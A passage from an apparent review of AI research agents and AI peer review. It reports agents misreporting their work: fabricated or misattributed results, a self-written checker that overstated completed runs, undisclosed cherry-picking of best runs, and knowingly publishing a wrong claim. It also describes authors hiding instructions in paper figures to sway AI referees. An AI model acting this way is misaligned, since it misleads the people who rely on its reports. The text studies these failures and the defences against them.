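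A second, independent test of those 575 would pass 64 true hypotheses and about 25 false ones, which raises the share to 72%. The prior makes a large difference to both figures:

| Prior | True after one positive test | True after two |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64% | 97% |
| 1% | 14% | 72% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 20% |

When ideas take a lot of work to test, researchers test only their best ones, so a larger share of those tends to be true. If a laboratory tests 100 carefully chosen hypotheses, of which 10% are true, it can expect eight true positives and four or five false ones. The agent with 10,000 hypotheses finds ten times as many true ones, but someone has to pick them out from 575 positives instead of about a dozen.

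An agent can raise the prior rather than lower it if it ranks hypotheses well and sends only the best ones to the laboratory, which is the purpose of Co-Scientist's tournament. The calculation then depends on how good the ranking is.

The second test also has to be independent of the first. Suppose a contaminated chemical caused many of the false positives, and the laboratory repeats the experiment with the same bottle. If half of the false positives pass again, only 21% of the hypotheses that pass both tests are true, instead of 72%. Another laboratory or a different kind of measurement would protect against such errors better than an exact repeat.

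Checking formal proofs has a false-positive rate close to zero, so nearly every accepted result is true, even if few of the candidates were likely to be true beforehand. OpenAI could therefore let its model fail on thousands of problems without accepting many false theorems, at least where the results had Lean proofs and the formal statements were right.

Without such a check, candidates are much less reliable. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a partly automated search through 700 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, which flagged 212 possible solutions. Of the 200 that graders assessed, 63 were correct and only 13 were meaningful, most of them rediscoveries.

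### More results than anyone can review

Google DeepMind calls agents "conjecture machines" because they produce many ideas and candidate solutions cheaply, while testing most of them is still slow and expensive. In materials science, AI has identified millions of crystal structures that should be stable, but chemists had made only several hundred of them when *From prediction to realization* was published.

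Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a survey in which Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech questioned 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. Of those who save time with AI, 46% use more than a quarter of the saved time to check its output.

In mathematics a computer can check correctness, but people still have to understand the results. Thang Luong, who led the work on Google DeepMind's mathematics agent Aletheia, expects "proof indigestion", in which AI produces breakthroughs faster than people can review them.

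Gusev and Bernal Neira ran into this problem in an experiment in September 2026. They gave groups of agents a topic or a whole field, a collection of papers, and computing tools, and told them to make progress and not stop. They supplied no scientific ideas. Most runs used Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, on subscriptions that cost $800 a month in total. At metered prices, the first four weeks would have cost more than $15,000.

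Within weeks the agents had produced material for 45 papers in five areas of optimisation theory and physical science, including 22 complete drafts. They also proposed eight programmes of catalysis experiments, which nobody has run. Gusev and Bernal Neira guess that checking each of these 53 items for correctness, novelty and usefulness would take three working days, and they think this estimate is more likely too low than too high. At that rate, one person would need about 160 working days, or more than seven months, to check them all.

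They found no major scientific error in the part they had checked. Some results have Lean proofs, but they had not yet confirmed that the formal statements match the drafts. This is encouraging, but without a measured error rate, it does not show how much of the rest is sound. Most of the claimed advances are small steps, like most results in ordinary journals. Such results may be harder to deal with than obvious nonsense because a reader cannot dismiss them quickly.

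The agents did catch some serious mistakes of their own. They had built a program that computes lower bounds for optimisation problems and a checker to certify the bounds, and they reported certified bounds for 269 of 289 benchmark problems. Another agent then audited the checker and found that it had accepted invalid steps. After repairs, only 188 of the old bounds passed, and a fresh run certified 203. None of the bounds turned out to be false, but dozens had lacked a valid justification, which shows that automatic checks written by agents need careful checking themselves.

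### Can machines clear the backlog?

Automated laboratories could take on some of the testing. A-Lab tried 353 recipes in 17 days, and Google DeepMind, Ginkgo Bioworks and Lila Sciences are investing in such laboratories. According to the formula above, their greatest benefit may come from repeating experiments. If an experiment is cheap, a laboratory can test each positive result a second and third time, preferably by different methods.

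Google DeepMind acknowledges, though, that these laboratories suit only some fields, are expensive and are still at an early stage. A-Lab shows another limit. Its robots could make and measure samples around the clock, but what they had made remained in question for more than two years. More robots would have produced more patterns for specialists to interpret.

Machine-checked proof could extend beyond its current use in mathematics. Much of physics and chemistry relies on mathematical reasoning, and agents make it practical to write that reasoning in Lean. Gusev and Bernal Neira point to theories of how gases stick to surfaces, which researchers have already formalised with every assumption stated. Formalisation also exposes old mistakes. Physicists widely used the generalised quantum Stein's lemma, a 2010 result, for thirteen years before someone found a gap in its proof. Lean has now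 checked a new proof, and formalising it revealed further small imprecisions.

A formal proof about gases applies to real gases only if its assumptions describe them, which only an experiment can show. Most sciences also lack the large library of checked results that mathematicians can build on. Luong expects that even mathematics will need to combine Lean with reviews in ordinary language. If so, mathematicians will still have to decide how far to trust a model as a referee.

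For claims that neither a robot nor a proof checker can settle, Gusev and Bernal Neira propose the kind of quality control factories use. Agents would review everything, experts would check a random sample of what the agents accepted, and the field would publish the error rate. To be 95% confident that fewer than 3% of accepted claims are wrong, the experts would have to check about 100 of them and find no errors. Sampling would save no work on a collection of 53 items, but checking 100 claims would be a small job in a field that receives thousands a year. Experts would have to repeat the check whenever the models changed.

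## What goes wrong inside an automated study, and does the paper show it?

Referees usually judge a study by its paper. When an agent has done the work, the paper may leave out how many experiments it ran or which data it really used. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested two systems for four flaws that a reader could easily miss:

- Inappropriate benchmark selection means testing a method on datasets that make it look good.
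- Data leakage means letting information from the test data into the training.
- Metric misuse means reporting whichever measure of success is most flattering.
- Post-hoc selection means running many attempts and reporting the best one without saying so.

The two systems were The AI Scientist v2, the version that writes its code from scratch, and Agent Laboratory, an open-source system that carries out a research idea and writes it up. Both ran on language models from 2025 or earlier.

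### A task with no answers to memorise

A model that has read much of the web may remember the answers to a well-known test, or choose a dataset just because it is popular. Luo and colleagues therefore invented a task. Each item is a row of coloured shapes, which is accepted or rejected according to a hidden rule. For example, a rule might accept rows with exactly three triangles and a red symbol in fourth place. The systems had to develop a program that predicts whether a row is accepted. Because the researchers wrote the rules, they controlled the difficulty and knew the best score an honest method could reach.

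To test how the systems select benchmarks, the researchers offered them 20 datasets under random names and asked for four. The list showed the best score so far for each dataset, which was higher for easier datasets. Agent Laboratory showed no preference for easy datasets, but it took the first four on the list in 82% of the runs in which it made a choice. The AI Scientist took 47% of its choices from the easiest of five difficulty levels, and 18% when the researchers removed the scores.

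To test for data leakage, the researchers flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels at random. If 20% of the labels are wrong, even a program that applies the rule perfectly scores only about 80%, so a higher score suggests that the system used the test labels. Agent Laboratory scored above the limit in one of 20 runs and The AI Scientist in five, with a perfect score in three of them. The code showed that neither system had used the test labels. They had worked with only part of the data or generated their own, and some of the papers did not mention this.

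The test for metric misuse offered two equally reasonable measures of accuracy, with errors planted so that results would look better on one than on the other. Neither system consistently chose the measure that made results look better, but their choices were arbitrary. Agent Laboratory reported only the shape-based measure in all 20 runs in which the instructions listed it first. The AI Scientist reported other measures instead of these two in 16 of 40 runs.

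### Choosing the winner on the test data

Post-hoc selection appeared in both systems. Machine-learning researchers normally choose between methods using validation data and use the test data only once, at the end. But in these systems, the model that picked the most promising experiment could also see the test scores.

Luo and colleagues gave this model five finished experiments, ranked from best to worst on every score. They then reversed the test scores and left the training and validation scores alone. If the test scores had not influenced the model, its choices would have stayed the same.

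| System | Experiment chosen | Original test scores | Reversed test scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Laboratory | Best on validation | 78.5% | 43.5% |
| Agent Laboratory | Worst on validation | 1% | 10% |
| The AI Scientist v2 | Best on validation | 82% | 31.5% |
| The AI Scientist v2 | Worst on validation | 0% | 49% |

This practice inflates results even if nobody intends it. Suppose 20 methods all have a true accuracy of 70%, and a system tests each on 1,000 examples. Chance gives each score a standard deviation of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 1,000), or about 1.4 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the best of the 20 will score about 72.7% on average. A paper that reports only this method will show a false improvement of nearly three points.

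The reversed scores were artificial. In a real study, validation and test scores usually agree, so biased selection would do less harm than the table suggests. Luo and colleagues showed that the selection step is biased, but did not measure how much this inflates results in finished papers.

### What an auditor can find

Luo and colleagues then asked another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to find the flaws. For each flaw, the model audited 200 projects, half of which had the flaw, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

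| Flaw | Accuracy from the paper alone | Accuracy with logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark selection | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Data leakage | 45.5% | 80% |
| Metric misuse | 49% | 73.5% |
| Post-hoc selection | 53.5% | 70% |
| Overall | 51.4% | 74% |

The auditor did no better than chance when it saw only the paper. It did much better when it also had the logs and code, but it still wrongly flagged 30% of the sound projects. If one paper in ten had a given flaw, this auditor would flag about 35 of every 100 papers, and someone would have to check all 35 to find the eight that had the flaw.

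The 74% may also be too high. Leakage and metric misuse were rare or absent in the real projects, so the researchers planted examples by hand, and these may be easier to find than natural ones. But Gemini 2.5 Flash is an old model, and a current one might do better.

### Newer agents

Nobody appears to have repeated these four tests on newer systems. The closest study is *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, October 2026), a benchmark for which ten scientists, mostly current or former staff of US national laboratories, proposed unpublished follow-ups to their own papers. Nine agents attempted all 15 problems, in fields such as plasma physics and quantum computing. Their instructions covered what a successful paper had to contain and how to behave, including a rule that every number had to trace back to an entry in the logs.

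None of the 135 papers met all the conditions, and 114 failed the integrity check. GPT-6 Astra passed that check on 11 of its 15 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol on six and Claude Opus 5.5 on four. The other six agents, including Claude Fable 5 and three open-weight models, never passed.

In 90 papers, the text did not match the code. In 85, reported numbers contradicted the recorded evidence, and 68 claimed work that the agent had not done. These were the most common problems, and none of them was among the four flaws from 2025. Agents used held-out data during development in 23 cases, a category that covers both leakage and selection on test data, and misreported a baseline's results in 15.

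Many of these errors began with an agent checking its own work too leniently. Claude Fable 5 planned one set of experiments at two sizes, but its program scheduled them at only one. The agent then wrote a checker that took its list of runs from the same program, so it reported 41 of 41 runs complete although four planned experiments had never started.

A single failed item failed the whole paper. When Lee and colleagues required only 90% of the items, Astra passed 13 times and Sol and Opus 5.5 nine times each, but the other six agents still never passed. The result also depends on the judge, which was GPT-6 Astra. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) regraded 30 of the papers with Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 12 of them, while Astra had passed six. Both judges found the fewest faults in papers by OpenAI's agents, so Astra's lead probably doesn't come only from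 a model favouring its own work.

Agents also still select results post hoc. Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe InnovationEval, a test that Epoch AI published in October 2026, in which agents made many nearly identical training runs and submitted the best one for each dataset. The agents disclosed this in passing or not at all, though their transcripts show that they were aware of it. Without the selection, little of the claimed improvement remained. Agents don't always do this. Kirgis and colleagues found no cherry-picking or similar manipulation in the shadow evaluations, though seven of the 11 collaborators had expected it.

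Human researchers make these mistakes too. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) cites a survey of 294 papers from 17 fields in which complex machine-learning models seemed to beat simpler ones. The advantage disappeared when the survey's researchers corrected for common kinds of data leakage.

### Invented results and misplaced ones

An agent can also report a result it never obtained. In *Evidence-Bound Autonomous Research (EviBound)*, Chen (2025) gave an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet eight small machine-learning tasks. The agent claimed success on all eight, but Chen could verify none of them. A claim counted as verified only if a tracking program held a record of the run and its output files. The agent did not have to use that program, so it may have done some of the work without leaving a record. Each task also ran only once, on a model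 that is now very old.

Larger tests have found the problem too. Alfaqeeh and colleagues report that MLR-Bench, a 2025 benchmark of machine-learning research, found fabricated or invalid results in about 80% of the cases its developers inspected. In *MLReplicate* (2026), an automated reviewer accepted 10 of 45 papers by six research systems, and experts then reviewed those 10. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) reports that 59% of those expert reviews identified fabricated or unsupported claims. The experts knew that an AI had written the papers, which may have made them stricter.

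Sometimes an agent recognises a problem and publishes anyway. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes an agent that found its own baseline was broken. The fix would have taken one line of code, but the agent left the baseline as it was and opened the abstract with a wrong claim. Another agent copied the answer key from a documentation file and never read the training data.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues tried to separate fabricated results from other unsupported ones. They traced 211 reported results from papers in the *Into the Unknown* benchmark back to the agents' files and found the right source for 158. Of the other 53, 47 appeared in the files as the value of something else, and six did not appear at all. In one paper, the score reported for the new method belonged to the baseline. They conclude that most unsupported numbers are real values that the agent attached to the wrong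 experiment.

They also searched the files for numbers they had deliberately made slightly wrong, and 88% of those matched something too. The files hold so many values that an invented number would usually match one by coincidence. For example, one reported "overhead" of 1.57 matched only a line recording that a step took 1.57 seconds. Some cases are clearly mix-ups, but we can't tell from the count of 47 to six how many of the others the agents invented.

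References have improved since the first chatbots, at least for models that can look them up. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) describes an early study in which 55% of GPT-3.5's citations and 18% of GPT-4's did not exist. *The Agentic Researcher* (2026), a practical guide, tells agents to confirm each paper's title, authors and year at its source before citing it. Agents still invent references, but automatic detectors overcount them. In *YouRA* (2026), which compares three research systems, people checked 62 citations that software had flagged as nonexistent and confirmed that 32 were. They also confirmed 64 of 85 flags for faked experimental results. These figures measure how reliable the flags are, not how often agents invent citations or results.

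### What developers release

Outsiders can look for such errors only if the developers release the necessary material. Of the 24 research systems that Ding and colleagues checked, 83% had released code, but only 38% had released the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run. The same share reported any method for checking that a result was new. Only the older CAMEO had a closed loop with an outside check.

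Even the 38% for seeds or traces overstates how many systems an auditor could check for post-hoc selection, because a seed only lets the auditor repeat the reported run. The auditor needs a full trace to see the runs that the paper left out.

The audit relies mainly on one coder's classifications. The figures for code and seeds are the most dependable, because the two coders agreed more often on released materials than on novelty checks. The sample is small, so each system accounts for about four percentage points. Most of the systems are for computing research, where releasing code is easier than in a laboratory science. Developers may also have checked for novelty without reporting it.

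### Execution traces

Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require logs and code with every paper that an agent produces. This requirement is the most direct remedy for post-hoc selection, because the logs include the discarded runs. It also exposes leakage and undisclosed changes to the data.

Traces help less with benchmark selection. Even with logs and code, the auditor wrongly flagged 42% of the projects whose choice of benchmark was sound. A log records which datasets the agent chose, but someone still has to judge whether they suited the question.

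An agent that writes its own trace can omit a failed run from it as easily as from the paper, so the scaffold should keep the trace where the agent cannot edit it. Size is also a practical problem. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues ran a program over the files behind the 135 papers, 16 sets of files were too large for their storage and another 15 took too long to process.

### Study contracts

A study contract is a plan that a person approves before the experiments begin and that software later compares with what the agent did. In *What Output-Only Review Cannot Verify*, Waks and Glocker (2026) propose that the contract fix the question, the data, the methods to compare, the measures of success and the list of runs. It also sets out what evidence each claim needs and which changes the agent may make without asking. A digital fingerprint of the approved plan reveals any later edits.

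Suppose the plan lists 24 runs and only 20 succeed. A referee who sees 20 consistent results has no reason to suspect a problem, but the contract requires the agent to account for the other four. The contract can therefore reveal post-hoc selection of results, a switch to a measure that makes the results look better, and the undisclosed use of a smaller dataset.

Waks and Glocker built eight pairs of study records, each with a clean version and one containing a planted fault. A simple program that had the approved plans caught all eight faults and raised no false alarms. They also gave the records, one at a time and without the full plans, to 18 language models, which flagged the fault in 104 of 144 cases. Almost all the models detected contradictions within a record, such as unequal computing budgets for two methods. Only one flagged a missing results file, and only two flagged a missing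 description of how the data had been split, because without the plan a model has no way to tell that these items were required.

The comparison favoured the program, which had the plan and also a rule written for each planted fault. The 104 also understates how careful the models were. They never called a faulty record clean, and in the other 40 cases they either declined to decide or gave no usable answer.

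A contract cannot correct a bad plan. If the plan names an easy benchmark, the agent can follow it exactly and still produce a misleading result. The contract also doesn't prevent the agent's expectations from influencing the defensible choices it makes while drafting the plan.

Checking the plan early can also save computing time. Chen's system checked each plan before the run and the output afterwards. Without the first check, two of the eight tasks failed, but the second check stopped both from being reported as successes. The first check mainly saved the agent time on runs that could not pass.

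### Linking each number to its source

Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a program that looks for the source of every number in a paper. It searches the agent's files for the number, then compares the words around the number in the paper with the labels in the file. A search for the number alone accepted 87% to 95% of the unsupported claims.

For example, one paper gave the half-chain entropy of a quantum system as 0.8749 bits. The program found 0.87487 in a results file, labeled "half_chain_entropy_bits". It then tried ten nearby values, such as 0.8747 and 0.8751. None matched as well, so it certified the number. Another paper reported a result of 0.1000, which appeared 24 times in the files. The best match was a configuration setting, so the program did not certify the result.

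People confirmed 78 (92%) of the 85 numbers that the program certified. The program certified only about a quarter of all results, but most of the others were also correct, so a missing certificate is not evidence of error. A language model that did the same job accepted 95% of the supported numbers, but also 19 of the 47 that came from the wrong place. Numbers that both methods accepted were almost always right.

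This remedy catches results that the agent attached to the wrong experiment and makes invented results harder to pass off. It does not catch post-hoc selection. If the agent reports only the best of 20 runs, the program would certify that result because it comes from a real file. The program would also certify an accurate report of an experiment with leaked data.

Agents could avoid many of these mix-ups by inserting numbers into the paper directly from the results files instead of retyping them, as Alfaqeeh and colleagues recommend.

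### Agents that reproduce papers

Another agent could repeat the study. Salunkhe and colleagues tested how well agents do this on 100 papers from the 2025 NeurIPS conference. For each paper, they chose one result to reproduce and set a tolerance and a computing budget. A language model graded each attempt from its logs and outputs rather than from the agent's report.

| What the original authors released | Papers reproduced by the best agent |
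|---|---|
| Code, data and trained model | 41% |
| Code and data | 27% |
| Data only | 15% |

The agents were unreliable judges of their own success. Across 400 attempts, four agents claimed 128 successes, and the grader confirmed 73. MiniMax-M2.7 claimed 43 successes but had 10, whereas DeepSeek-V4-Flash claimed 19 and had 27. The most common mistake, made in 63 attempts, was rebuilding a method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. Failed attempts used on average only 29% of their computing budget.

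Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of the cost, so the best current agents may do considerably better. Results also depend on how hard the task is. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that leading agents scored below 20% at replicating whole papers, while recent models have almost mastered CORE-Bench, which only requires rerunning code that already works.

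For now, an agent's failure to reproduce a paper is only weak evidence against the paper. Suppose 10% of papers report a result that nobody could reproduce, and an agent reproduces 41% of the others. If the agent fails on a paper, the chance that its result is irreproducible rises only from 10% to 16%. A success is much more informative because it shows that the described method produces the reported number, which is evidence that the result wasn't invented and that the paper matches its code.

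An exact rerun can repeat a lucky result, so an agent checking for post-hoc selection has to use new random seeds and, if possible, new test data. Reproduction also preserves design flaws. If the original agent trained on the test data or chose an easy benchmark, an agent that follows the same method will get the same inflated score.

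## Can AI systems review each other's research?

An AI system can referee a paper for a few cents, so in principle it could review the backlog of papers that research agents create. The quality of its reviews depends mostly on what material it can examine. AI referees that read only the text raise many fair objections but are bad at telling flawed papers from sound ones. They do much better when they can check the code and data.

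### The AI Scientist's automated reviewer

The best-known automated reviewer is built into The AI Scientist. The reviewer runs on OpenAI's o4-mini, a small model from 2025, and combines five reviews of a paper into one decision. Lu and colleagues compared its decisions with the ICLR conference's decisions on the same papers. Their human benchmark was a 2021 experiment in which two NeurIPS committees judged the same submissions.

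| Reviewer | Rejected papers it accepted | Accepted papers it rejected | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated, papers from 2017–2024 | 45% | 17% | 69% |
| Automated, papers from 2025 | 52% | 17% | 66% |
| Human committee, 2021 | 17% | 52% | 66% |

The 2025 papers are the fairer test, because o4-mini could not have seen them during training.

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of accepted papers that the reviewer also accepts and the share of rejected papers that it also rejects. For the 2025 papers, it is (83% + 48%) / 2, or about 66%. Plain accuracy can mislead when one verdict is more common. A reviewer that rejected every 2025 paper in the sample would have been right 56% of the time, but its balanced accuracy would be 50%, the same as random guessing.

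The human committee had the same balanced accuracy but made the opposite errors. If a conference accepted 30 of 100 papers, the automated reviewer would accept about 25 of those 30 and 36 of the other 70, so most of its acceptances would be papers the conference rejected. A second human committee would accept about 14 of the 30 and 12 of the 70.

The comparison is rough because the human figures come from different papers at a different conference. A committee also knows roughly how many papers the conference can take, while the automated reviewer judges each paper by itself. With a stricter cutoff, the automated reviewer would accept fewer weak papers but also reject more good ones.

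### Why agreement is not error detection

Suppose an agent trained its model on the test data, and ICLR accepted the paper because no referee looked at the code. An automated reviewer scored on agreement with ICLR's decision would do better by missing the leak and accepting the paper than by finding the leak and rejecting it.

Conference decisions also don't reliably show whether a paper contains errors, for other reasons. Referees reject many sound papers for being unoriginal or unclear. Kirgis and colleagues point out that NeurIPS asks its referees to examine the core arguments but not to verify every line. The conference's own experiments suggest that half of the variation in review scores is subjective.

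The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, another automated referee, agrees with human reviewers about as much as they agree with one another, but this does not guarantee that its recommendations are sound. Its scores have a correlation of 0.42 with those of human reviewers, where 1 would mean the same ranking and 0 no relation. Human reviewers' scores have a correlation of 0.41 with one another, according to Kong and colleagues. When the agents in the shadow evaluations sent it early drafts, it recommended acceptance, but the original authors later rejected both finished papers. Both agents cited the favourable reviews in their final reports.

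The agents' own reviewer was much harsher, but not necessarily more accurate. Both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have done just as well. A proper test needs both flawed papers and corrected versions of them, to check whether the reviewer accepts bad papers or rejects good ones.

### A society of 936 agents

One such test was part of a much larger experiment, reported in *A Society of AI Scientists*, a preprint that Rehaan Ahmad, Samuel Schmidgall and 41 co-authors published on 19 November 2026. For twelve weeks, 936 agents from 35 human-run laboratories shared a preprint server and a chat workspace. Maier (2026) describes the results in detail in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*.

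The experiment began with one laboratory and grew to five, then 35. People provided the hardware, budgets and research topics but were not supposed to write code, fix bugs or edit papers. About two-thirds of the agents ran on Claude models. The agents wrote 936 studies and exchanged about 9,500 messages in 229 chat rooms they created. Most of the experiments trained or examined small open-weight language models, so other agents could check the results by running code. A ledger linked 1.92 million reported numbers to the files they came from.

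In the first laboratory, 20 of 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publication, sometimes within hours of announcing them. Only 22.6% of all the studies reported support for their main hypothesis. Other agents recalculated some of the main results from the saved files and reproduced every one they tested.

In these audits, the numbers matched the files, but the conclusions were less reliable. Of 552 abstracts that reported a non-significant result, 68% presented it as proof of no effect, although a small study can easily miss a real effect. In another case, agents plotted thousands of error messages from a service that was refusing requests, then described the pattern as a "collapse" of self-improvement.

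### What the agent referees caught

In the final week, one laboratory's agents founded the Journal of Agent Research. It handled 1,408 reviews for $52.65, or less than four cents each. Most of the experiment's evidence on AI review comes from this journal.

Its referees normally read only the text. In a test on 16 drafts with a known flaw, they caught the flaw in 11, but they also raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions. If an objection counts as a vote to reject, their balanced accuracy was (11/16 + 6/16) / 2, or 53%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

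The corrected versions disclosed the limitation, and the referees apparently reacted to the disclosure. The journal's editor, itself an agent, concluded that such referees "cannot tell a disclosed weakness from a hidden one". Some of the 10 objections may still have been reasonable, because a weakness can matter even if the paper admits it. But an author who hides a problem would face hardly more criticism than one who reports it, which gives authors less reason to report problems.

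The editor did better by looking at the code. When a lapse in credit stopped the referees, it inspected three waiting submissions and within 15 minutes found a mismatch between code and claim in each:

- A program that was supposed to verify answers looked them up in the answer key.
- A prompt gave the model the functions it was supposed to discover.
- A script replaced failed attempts with the correct answer.

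Less than two minutes after the editor posted a warning, another agent checked its own submission, found that benchmark answers had leaked into the experiment and withdrew the paper. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, and the result was no longer statistically significant.

The text-only reviews still helped identify problems worth checking. A guest editor turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into scripts and ran them on the authors' data. For example, if a referee says that one unusual dataset may have produced the whole improvement, a script can remove that dataset and recalculate. The main conclusion failed in 77 of 156 tests of major criticisms and in 24 of 120 tests of minor ones. The referees' severity ratings were therefore somewhat informative, but about half of the major criticisms did not overturn the conclusion.

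### Agents' papers compared with human papers

Ahmad and colleagues compared papers by AI agents with 202 matched preprints by humans from the same months. Two Gemini models rated the full texts on a 10-point scale, with authorship hidden.

| Criterion | Agents' average score minus humans' |
|---|---|
| Claims in line with the evidence | +2.08 |
| Experimental rigour | +2.01 |
| Detail needed to reproduce the work | +1.27 |
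| Significance | −0.30 |
| Novelty | −0.39 |

Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* (2026) reported that the agents produced more rigorous research than humans, but their overall advantage came entirely from the first laboratory, which had a structured procedure for replicating results. Papers from the other 34 laboratories did not differ significantly from the human preprints.

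Another problem is that the judges were language models that read only the text. In the same experiment, all 21 set-ups of text-only judges failed a simple check using text with its words scrambled. A paper can describe careful controls that its code never ran, and a judge without the code would probably give it a high score for rigour.

A second comparison found a much larger gap in novelty. Ahmad and colleagues compared 125 of the agents' studies with 166 papers accepted at major conferences in 2025 and 2026. All were about continual learning, the agents' largest research topic, which is the problem of teaching a model new things without making it forget old ones. Of the human papers, 90% introduced something new, such as a method, a benchmark or a phenomenon, compared with 20% of the agents' studies. And 76% of the human papers offered a fix that beat the strongest existing method, compared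 with 11% of the agents' studies. Most of the agents' studies diagnosed a problem in a test environment the agents had built themselves, but didn't offer a solution.

This comparison favours the humans, because their papers had already passed a selection that rewards new methods and the agents' studies had not. Selection alone seems unlikely to explain a gap of 70 percentage points, though. The gap also raises doubts about the Gemini judges, whose novelty scores for human and agent papers differed by only 0.39 points. The two comparisons used different papers, but if the gap in continual learning is typical, the judges' scores largely failed to reflect it.

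### Shared blind spots

Many of the 936 agents ran on the same few model families, and Maier reports that they shared blind spots as a result. This limits how much a second referee can add. If two referees each miss a share m of the errors, and r is the correlation between their misses, then:

share that both miss = m² + r × m × (1 − m)

Suppose two referees each miss 20% of errors. If their misses are independent, the correlation r is 0 and both miss only 4% of the errors. If r is 0.5, both miss 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 12%, three times as many. If they always miss the same errors, the second referee catches nothing the first missed, and the figure stays at 20%.

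Adding more referees does not solve this. A hypothetical collection of papers contains 900 errors, 100 of which no referee from a certain model family can detect, perhaps because a common textbook makes the same mistake. Each referee also misses 10% of the other 800, independently of the other referees, so it misses 180 errors in total, or 20%. The correlation between any two referees' misses is then 0.5.

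| Number of referees | Errors all miss if independent | Errors all miss with the shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 180 | 180 |
| 2 | 36 | 108 |
| 3 | 7 | 101 |
| 5 | Fewer than 1 | 100 |

The AI Scientist's five reviews all come from o4-mini, so the last column applies to them. Averaging them removes some random variation, but it cannot reveal an error that o4-mini never detects. The correlation of 0.5 is only an example, and the real figure will depend on the models and the type of error.

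Letting the referees discuss a paper may not help either. Ding and colleagues argue that models that share training will often find the same false claims plausible, so a debate can end in confident agreement on a wrong answer. Models also tend to give up a correct answer when a peer confidently contradicts it. Consistent verdicts don't guarantee reliability. Ding and colleagues cite an audit by Norman and colleagues (2026) in which judge models gave very similar verdicts when asked again, but the order in which they saw the options strongly influenced those verdicts.

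An obvious response is to use models from different developers. Agents4Science 2025, a conference that required AI authorship, used GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4 as reviewers, according to *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025). Petter Törnberg of the University of Amsterdam created MoltJournal, a preprint server for agents. It draws its review panels from different model families where possible (Torres, 2026, in *No. 036* of the newsletter The Hallway Track).

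Different models can disagree, as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra did over papers from the *Into the Unknown* benchmark. But developers train their models on much of the same text, and all three Agents4Science reviewers learned from sample reviews from the same conference. A test that runs the code, or a new measurement, can also fail, but usually for different reasons than a model's review, so it adds more than another model's opinion.

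### Leniency and familiar writing

Kong and colleagues find in their survey that AI referees tend to give higher scores than humans do and sometimes judge rejected papers acceptable. Similarly, the main fault of the AI Scientist's reviewer was accepting too many papers. But the agents' own reviewer in the shadow evaluations was strict, so the pattern does not hold for every set-up.

AI referees have also seemed to prefer AI-written papers. Research that Kong and colleagues cite attributes most of this preference to leniency towards weak papers. Suppose a referee adds two points to every weak paper and none to strong ones. If eight in ten AI-written papers and three in ten human-written papers are weak, the AI-written papers gain 1.6 points on average and the human-written ones 0.6. The referee appears to favour AI-written papers, although it gives equally weak papers the same bonus.

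There is also evidence of a real preference for familiar text. Ding and colleagues cite Wataoka and colleagues (2024), who found that models give higher scores to text they can easily predict, regardless of its quality. A model can usually predict its own writing easily. Leniency could still account for most of the apparent preference in paper reviews, with familiarity accounting for the rest.

Both biases make it harder to interpret scores that developers report for their own systems. Torres (2026) notes in *No. 027* that AI reviewers rate papers written by Google's ScientistTwo, from September 2026, above human papers accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. A preference for familiar writing could put weaker papers ahead of better ones, while leniency towards weak papers could by itself only narrow the gap between them. ScientistTwo's papers may also be better, but human experts would have to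 read them to find out.

The bias grows if developers use a reviewer's scores to train or select the agents that write the papers. Ding and colleagues warn that this optimizes the agents for whatever the reviewer scores highly, such as confident phrasing or a familiar structure. The scores can keep rising after the research has stopped improving.

### Manipulation

Some authors also try to influence AI referees by hiding instructions in a paper where human readers will not notice them. Torres reports that the researcher Nick Brown found figures in published papers that contained hidden requests for AI reviewers to give a positive assessment.

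Editors can search for hidden instructions. According to Kong and colleagues, authors can also raise AI scores considerably by rewording and repackaging a paper without changing the research. This is harder to police because improving the presentation is a normal part of writing. The latest models resist some kinds of manipulation better than older ones.

These weaknesses affect ordinary journals and conferences too. According to an estimate cited by Kong and colleagues, AI helped write at least 15.8% of the reviews at ICLR 2024, and nearly half of the submissions received at least one such review.

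### AI review as a first filter

AI review is easiest to justify as a first step before a person reads the paper. A review costs under four cents, so a journal could check every submission for mismatched numbers, missing baselines and claims that go beyond the evidence. Torres cites an example from the political scientist Carlisle Rainey of the kind of mistake that human referees routinely overlook. Someone enters 2 in a statistical model as a variance, but the software reads it as a standard deviation, so the variance becomes 4. Rainey expects a coding agent to catch this kind of mistake.

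In a study that Kong and colleagues describe, 45 expert scientists assessed the quality of reviews of papers from the *Nature* family of journals. They found that AI reviewers could do better than the best human reviewers in some respects, but had recurring weaknesses.

A lenient reviewer does less harm as a first filter than as the final judge. In the earlier example of 100 submissions, the AI Scientist's reviewer would reject about 39, and the conference would have rejected 34 of those too. If people then read only the other 61, they would save more than a third of the work but lose five of the 30 papers the conference would have accepted. A journal could avoid this loss by having the AI list possible problems for the human referees, without letting it reject anything.

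The best-tested arrangement gives people even more control, because they review the papers and a language model only comments on their reviews. A randomised trial of this arrangement at ICLR 2025 covered 22,467 reviews. About 27% of the referees updated their reviews in response to the comments. Kong and colleagues report that quality improved in 89% of cases, presumably among the updated reviews, and that acceptance rates did not change. The trial measured the quality of the reviews, so it does not show whether the referees found more errors.

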